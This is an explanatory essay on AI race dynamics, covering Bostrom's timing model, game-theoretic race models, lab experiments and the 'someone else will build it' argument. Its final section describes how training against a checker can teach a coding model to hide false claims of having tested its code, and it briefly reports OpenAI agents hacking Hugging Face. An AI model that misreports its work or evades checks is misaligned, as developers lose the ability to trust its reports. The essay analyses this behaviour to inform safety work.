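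In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching immediately increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. That is true for any risk below about 97%.

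Waiting is usually better than never launching, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's research reduces the risk from AI by more than people's risk of dying from ordinary causes during the year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after about seven years, when the risk is about 10%.

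This result depends on his assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which he gets by dividing one by 40. But most people die late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best time is after roughly 12 years, when the risk is about 3%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research goes fastest once there is a finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He makes no policy recommendation and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

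A threshold of 3% or 10% doesn't necessarily justify the company that accepted a 1% risk, because Jones and Bostrom weigh the risk against everything AI could ever bring, whereas one company's launch usually brings some of those benefits forward by a few months or takes customers from a rival. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it launched, about 0.2% of the world's population would die during a three-month delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of delaying until safety work has reduced the risk.

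### People who did not agree to the risk

A few people at an AI company would decide whether to take a risk on everyone's behalf, including healthy young people who would rather wait, whereas a patient considering risky surgery decides for themselves. Bostrom himself argues that people's interests differ, since those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Adding up everyone's expected years of life does not give the company permission to risk their lives. The company is also poorly placed to judge the risk because it collects the profit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

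Consent cannot mean that every person must agree. Planes fly over people who never agreed to it, and someone dying of cancer might object to delaying AI as strongly as others object to its risks. But for ordinary risks, elected governments set limits and victims can claim compensation. Nobody could be compensated for extinction, so the case for deciding publicly beforehand is stronger. This is an objection to a company choosing the level of risk by itself, but it leaves open whether a public body should accept some risk.

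Future people cannot consent to the risk, and Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that leaving them out is the correct approach. Some philosophers think that failing to bring people into existence wrongs nobody. If future lives do count, they can outweigh the benefits of speed. For example, if a trillion people would live in the future should humanity survive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten billion lives on average, while about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future is given more weight. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

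Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Developers who hope to live for centuries could therefore take a larger risk than humanity should, even if they expected a failure to kill them along with everyone else.

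## Does competition push developers into risks that none of them wants?

The developers discussed so far weighed each risk without considering competitors. A developer that has a rival may lose the market if it holds back and the rival doesn't.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning. Each developer that rushes adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and both lose C.

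If both developers are careful, each expects 50. If only one rushes, they avoid disaster 90% of the time, so the one that rushes expects 0.9 × 90 − 0.1C, or 81 − 0.1C, and its careful rival expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1C, or 9 − 0.1C. If both rush, they are equally likely to win but avoid disaster only 81% of the time, so each expects 0.81 × 50 − 0.19C, or 40.5 − 0.19C.

| What a developer expects | C = 100 | C = 330 | C = 1000 |
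|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 71 | 48 | −19 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | −1 | −24 | −91 |
| Both rush | 21.5 | −22.2 | −149.5 |

At C = 100, each developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and each expects 21.5, when each could have expected 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 1000, being careful is always better. At C = 330, each developer does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both rush and one where both are careful. In either, neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

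Against a careful rival, a developer does better by rushing if 81 − 0.1C > 50, which means C < 310. Against a rival that also rushes, it does better by rushing if 40.5 − 0.19C > 9 − 0.1C, which means C < 350. At C = 300, for example, both developers rush and each expects to lose 16.5. Each would rather the race had never begun, but a developer that stayed careful while the other rushed would expect to lose 21.

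Competition therefore pushes a developer to rush unless a disaster would cost it more than three times the prize. A company can't lose more than its own value, so if it hopes to win more than about a third of that value, the threat of financial loss alone will never be enough to remove this pressure. Its leaders might still hold back if they feared for their own lives.

### Racing to the precipice

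Much of the formal work on AI races starts from *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about sharing the profits of AI, builds on its model. In that model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses, once, a safety level from 0 to 1. The safety level is both the probability that the team's AI is safe and the amount that precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

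A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability that its AI avoids disaster, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − g. Its expected payoff would then be about s − g, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking when es > g, so the leader can't choose a safety level above g/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity lowers this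 to 60%, and a lead larger than e removes the danger.

More teams make the race riskier because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. The risk also depends on how much skill matters. The table below assumes full enmity and skill spread evenly between 0 and a maximum of 1 or 5. With a maximum of 1, a team can make up for any difference in skill by giving up all safety, but with a maximum of 5 it often can't.

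| Teams | Maximum skill | Disaster risk if no team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Disaster risk if every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 39% |

Information about rivals' progress increases the risk here because a developer that knows it is close behind the leader also knows it can win by giving up only a little safety.

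The percentages are high partly because the model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and partly because they are calculated for full enmity, which is an extreme case. If e is 0.1, the risk for two informed teams with a maximum skill of 1 falls from 67% to about 10%. The model also cannot represent a disaster that a team considers much worse than losing to its worst enemy, which is how most people would regard extinction.

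### Why a bigger disaster might not deter anyone

In the opening example, a large enough C made both developers careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

Two players each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI, which costs the leader I. With probability p the system is aligned and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. Otherwise both players lose D. The leader expects (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the follower expects SpV − (1 − p)D. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)pV > I, however large D is.

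Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being aligned, and a disaster costs each player D = 1000. The winner gets V if the system is aligned, and the loser gets nothing. Going first beats going second if V is more than about 11, but deployment is profitable only if V is more than about 122. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys at an expected loss because coming second would be worse. If D doubles to 2000, the lower limit stays at 11 and the upper one rises to 233, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan therefore predicts that a smaller accident would not slow the race just by convincing everyone that D is large.

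This depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally risky system. In the opening example, C still mattered because a careful developer avoided adding its own 10%. If both of Tan's players could wait, waiting would avoid the disaster and D would matter again. Tan also assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, but he compares the players' payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out the benefit of further research during a delay. His result describes the end of a race in which neither side believes the other will ever stop. It gives weaker support for the claim that a race has to reach that point.

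Tan suggests two ways out. A regulator could make the player that deploys first pay a penalty that its rival does not. For that player to be as cautious as would be best for the two players together, the penalty would have to be 2D. Tan admits that nobody could afford this, though a smaller penalty would help. The players could also share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of it. If a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, D affects its decision again, but as a reason to deploy first.

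### When both sides could agree to stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, rather than assuming that the rival will race regardless. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance, based on surveys of experts, that it loses control of its system, which reduces each state's payoff by C.

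Their formulas also give two limits, about 1.6 and 8.9 for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Whatever the other does, each state races below 1.6 and pauses above 8.9. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A gap between the states creates a further problem. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

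Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and anyone who thinks losing control would mean extinction would probably put C well above 9. However, governments act on what they believe about C and about the 15%. The researchers cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising. This evidence shows that officials take the risk more seriously than they did, but not that they fear it more than losing to a rival.

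### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In both models, players choose once or compare their options at a single moment, but real companies can respond to each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

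In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a technology. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends by the time the risk of continuing outweighs the gain from pulling ahead. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm has a reason to continue only while that month carries less than a 3% risk of disaster. Once the risk passes that level, a firm can stop and expect its rival to see this and stop too, because continuing alone would no longer be worth the risk. This limits the race, but the race can still expose everyone else to a risk approaching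 3% a month, which is enormous.

This restraint can break down. If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. When trust is moderate, detecting a stop faster can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

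*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can also slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only once the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

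If the risk of going beyond the safe level is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and if it is high, pacing is. In between, both are equilibria. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, safety research moves at half of top speed, and the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safe level. The middle range then runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. In that range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

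Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but it does not always end the race. This is clearest when risk grows in proportion to how far capabilities exceed the safe level. In the paper's numerical example, when safety research moves at half of top speed, racing remains an equilibrium if each unit of distance beyond the safe level adds no more than about 7.5 to the disaster rate. That limit is just under 4.8 at 90% of top speed and falls only to 4 as safety research approaches top speed. Racing can persist even then because firms pull ahead of the safe level very slowly. The danger takes a long time to build up, so a firm that slows down gives up its position to avoid a small immediate risk.

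Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms use new models internally before anyone outside sees them, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators see a company's internal work. In their model, information about rivals helps because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. Such information makes matters worse in "Racing to the precipice" because teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other's moves.

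### How much depends on the winner taking everything

Developers have little reason to rush if coming second is nearly as good as winning. In the opening example, the loser got nothing, and rushing was worthwhile only if C was below 310 against a careful rival, or below 350 against a rival that also rushed. If the winner got 60 and the loser 40, those limits would fall to 22 and 30.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of this contest from that of the externality. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They reach it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three were under the same limit on the fraction of their computing that goes to research, they would take 69 months and the chance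 would fall to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

These figures don't measure how strong the competition really is. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing developers give half of their computing to research. He then sets the competition in his model just strong enough to make that choice rational, so much of its importance comes from his assumptions. The more useful result may be that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Several companies have had to consider this since the 2026 debate about pacing.

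The main reason to expect a single winner is that AI may speed up its own development. In Gan's model, development takes 18 months and developers are only halfway after 15, so one three months behind still has half the distance to go when the leader finishes. Tan assumes the loser's share is close to zero because AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance.

Competition today looks very different, with Anthropic and OpenAI both growing quickly and customers still responding to price cuts. Philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the idea that winning an AI race would bring a decisive advantage. A leader would have to turn better software into factories, weapons or control of markets before its rivals caught up, and a three-month lead may not be long enough. However, the current market is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

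The evidence doesn't justify treating a winner-take-all outcome as certain, but if developers expect one, they will act accordingly, and that can start a race even if they are wrong. Governments and companies therefore have a reason to be careful about describing AI as a race that only one side can win.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, though a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In both Gan's model and "Racing to the precipice", adding competitors increases the pressure to take risks. Two-player results therefore probably overstate how easily restraint can spread, at least if many of those programmes could reach the frontier.

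The models also treat safety only as a competitive disadvantage. But a developer might attract customers by being more careful, which could push its rivals to do the same. Supporters of this idea call it a "race to the top".

In most of the models, the players also agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree, and whichever developer thinks the danger is smallest has the least reason to wait. None of the models includes a board, a safety team or an election, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government is made up of many people who compete with one another.

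Nearly all of these models also leave out the public. Fudenberg and Koh count only profits when they call an outcome good for both firms. Gan points out that even his common rule serves the developers' joint interest rather than society's, because it leaves out customers' benefits and everyone else's losses.

### Races in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 341 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. The game builds on a family of models that includes *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe development is faster but only the company that chooses it bears the risk.

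In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, or the players split the prize if they were tied.

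The winner, or each player in a tie, could then lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, compared with 27 each if both always chose Unsafe. With a 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

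The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but they found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their play either. In a group added later, with a 10% maximum, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads as each side responds to the other. But in the planned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

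The evidence for the paper's title is also weak. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and whether this result was statistically significant depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. The researchers warn against interpreting these patterns as causal. The players also risked only their own points, so the experiment leaves out the risk to others on which most of the theory depends.

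Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%.

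Players with similar averages can still play differently. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns. People's games covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people, even if its average matches theirs.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Larger models may do much better.

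The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits a fear of falling behind. When the researchers asked it to play an executive who was comfortable with risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

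## Does "someone less careful will build it" justify building it?

The developers in the race models want the prize for themselves. A developer that cared only about humanity might still join the race if it expected someone more reckless to win otherwise.

### Two worlds compared

Supporters of this argument compare a world where a careful developer helps build advanced AI with one where it stays out. They claim that the technology is coming anyway, that the careful developer would build it more safely than the others, and that its presence makes the others safer, or at least no more dangerous.

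Suppose that if the careful developer stays out, there is a 90% chance that another company builds superintelligence, and that this company's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 18%. If the careful developer joins, somebody is certain to build it. There is a 30% chance that the careful developer builds it first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that another company does, with a 20% risk. The total risk is now 17%, so joining helps slightly. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

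| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18% | 17% |
| Without it, the chance that others build is only 80% | 16% | 17% |
| Its own system carries a 15% risk | 18% | 18.5% |
| The others hurry, which raises their risk to 22% | 18% | 18.4% |
| The others copy its precautions, which lowers their risk to 16% | 18% | 14.2% |

A modest error in any of the three claims reverses the answer. The largest benefit comes from influencing the others, since they usually win.

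### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases Anthropic's strategy on this kind of influence. Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

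He also admits that although a leading company has more influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the strategy still works from behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and good practice, and draws its rivals into both races. If the best practice in the industry is still far from adequate, as he believes, the gains in practice don't make up for the faster race to superintelligence. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

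Some of Anthropic's caution has cost it money. In October 2026, replying to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to Mythos, support for California's AI law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that its rivals became more careful as a result.

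### How the same reasoning started two companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The company's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, committed it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and to trying to build AGI directly. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. That promise could end a race, but only if OpenAI judged the rival careful enough.

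OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI, which gave the industry another competitor. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like push towards more powerful models.

Anthropic's founders did not set out to lead that race. In an early podcast interview quoted in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" of other organisations. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 after almost two years, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see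 pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei later conceded the company could have handled better.

The safety talk may have been sincere. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders meant what they said. A sincere developer could take every one of these steps, because at each point falling behind would seem bad for safety as well as for business.

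### Deployment as defence

Some people argue that careful developers should also deploy powerful AI quickly, to protect everyone from other people's AI.

The case for building it is strongest in cyber defence. If attackers will soon have a model that finds software flaws, defenders need one sooner to repair those flaws. A developer can give such a model to the people who maintain important software without releasing it to everyone, and a repaired flaw generally stays repaired. In biology, by contrast, Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, so the effects of giving both sides better AI would not cancel out.

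In the same essay, Amodei makes a military version of the argument. He writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and AI-based defences, denies chips to its adversaries and admits any country that meets its standards.

A still more ambitious idea is to use one's own AI to stop anyone from building a worse one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. This is a critic's interpretation, and Anthropic has not published such a plan. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would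 leave little time for the research.

All these defences can look like threats to the other side. A model that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. Amodei imagines an AI workforce of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million on military strategy and 10 million on weapons research. An American official may see this as protection, but a Chinese official has no reliable way to tell whether it is, and by Amodei's own comparison cannot risk being three years behind. If China then speeds up, the Americans will take this as proof that they were right to hurry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials in one could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

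A defence also has to work, and a misaligned system in charge of a country's networks or drones would endanger that country. The more urgent the threat seems, the less time there is to check the system.

Amodei no longer thinks that the threat justifies maximum speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He expects that even an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. But he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

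In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. On that view, no American company can be careful enough by itself. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The pause would be partly to find out whether someone else will build it, a possibility Amodei considers likely enough to be a reason not to pause.

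### When every developer believes it

If three companies each believe that the other two are less careful, all three will build, and each can correctly point to the others as proof that the technology is coming anyway, even if all three would rather nobody built it. At least two of them must be wrong about being the most careful. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, believing they can sprint more carefully than their neighbour.

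The argument also gives a company a reason to think badly of its rivals. Zarkesh writes that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it is for the company to justify its own speed. There is some evidence for a charitable view. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded figures that measure how well a model predicts text, without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but allows that OpenAI may prefer a pacing rule based on this measure because it would suit OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to Fortune (2026).

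A developer can also use the argument to excuse any level of risk, because it compares risks without setting a maximum. It would justify building a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if a rival's system had a 45% chance. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but such limits are hard to keep while rivals advance. Zarkesh cites the company's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions as a concession to competition, while Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Nate Soares, who writes as So8res, does not claim to know whether building the technology more safely than competitors is moral. But *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

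Developers also struggle to judge their own carefulness without bias. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Anthropic's track record is also short. Hundreds of OpenAI agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic has had no incident as severe. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks this is partly luck.

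Even if one developer really is more careful than another, that may not matter. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers understand these systems so poorly that the builder's intentions would make no difference. If the risk is about 95% whoever wins the race, it hardly matters whether the winner is careful.

### Is it wrong if someone else would have done it?

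Philosophers have discussed the same excuse for decades. Glover (1975) considers it very hard to challenge for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences. One of his cases is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else will take if you refuse. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, he accepts that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but thinks people are often mistaken about whether their acts make a difference.

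In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for taking 100 beans, the equivalent of one lunch. Similarly, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks cannot count its contribution as zero just because nobody would notice it. Kagan (2011) adds that an act that usually changes nothing may occasionally trigger a large harm. If one launch in 20 provokes a rival into skipping a vital test, each launch causes, on average, a twentieth of the resulting harm.

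Derek Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because of the harm that several people's acts do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines this view. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to excuse both. Two AI companies are in a similar position if each cites the other as its reason for building.

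Others reject the appeal to consequences. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a person should refuse to take part in evil even if it will happen anyway. A careful developer could answer that if its refusal made a catastrophe more likely, it would be avoiding complicity by putting other people at greater risk. This reply is good when refusal does raise the risk, so it depends on the estimates in the table.

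The excuse also works better for an employee than for a founder. MacAskill (2014) applies replaceability to career choice, where the effect of taking a job depends on what would have happened if someone else had taken it. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped by this comparison, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. But someone who founds a new AI company adds a competitor instead of filling a vacancy, and few other people could raise the billions of dollars it needs. Ordinary moral judgment seems to reflect this difference. In the experiments in *If not me, then who?*, people held someone more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace.

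### What would support the argument

To show that the technology is coming anyway, a developer would need evidence that its rivals would advance about as fast without its work. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese companies, which train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. The argument that the technology is coming anyway would be stronger if Chinese progress turned out to depend little on American models.

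Outside evaluators could test whether one developer is more careful than its rivals if they had the same access to every company and used the same tests. A developer's own safety reports can't show this, because its rivals write theirs differently.

The evidence that Anthropic influences its competitors is mixed. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This fits a race to the top, but governments were pressing all three companies for such frameworks at the time. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still believes the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A rival giving up speed or revenue to match Anthropic would be more convincing evidence than a rival publishing a similar document.

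A developer could also state in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to stop. Hassabis has partly done this by saying he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, but he has not specified what would convince him that they had.

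## Why might developers believe that a dangerous system is safe?

A promise like Amodei's, to stop if his company no longer believes it can build AI safely, protects people only if the company would notice when that belief became false. Developers test each model, train away the faults they find and test again, and at every stage they can become more confident than the evidence justifies.

### How training can hide a fault

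Training a model to pass a check may remove only the bad behaviour that the check detects. Suppose a coding model falsely claims to have tested its code in 10% of its tasks, and an automatic checker catches 80% of these false claims. The developer penalises every one that is caught and keeps training until the checker finds none. The model may have learned to report honestly, or it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of false claim that the checker catches. In the second case, it still makes false claims in 2% of its tasks, or more if it has switched to the kinds that the checker misses. The checker finds nothing in either case, so the developer can't tell from its results whether the model has become honest.

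A model can learn to make false claims without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the penalty, and an undetected false claim avoids it as well as an honest claim does.

As a precaution, developers can keep a second checker that plays no part in training. If both checkers find fewer cases of a fault, the fault itself has probably gone. But the second checker also gradually becomes less useful. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the second checker has selected for passing that checker, even without using it as a reward.

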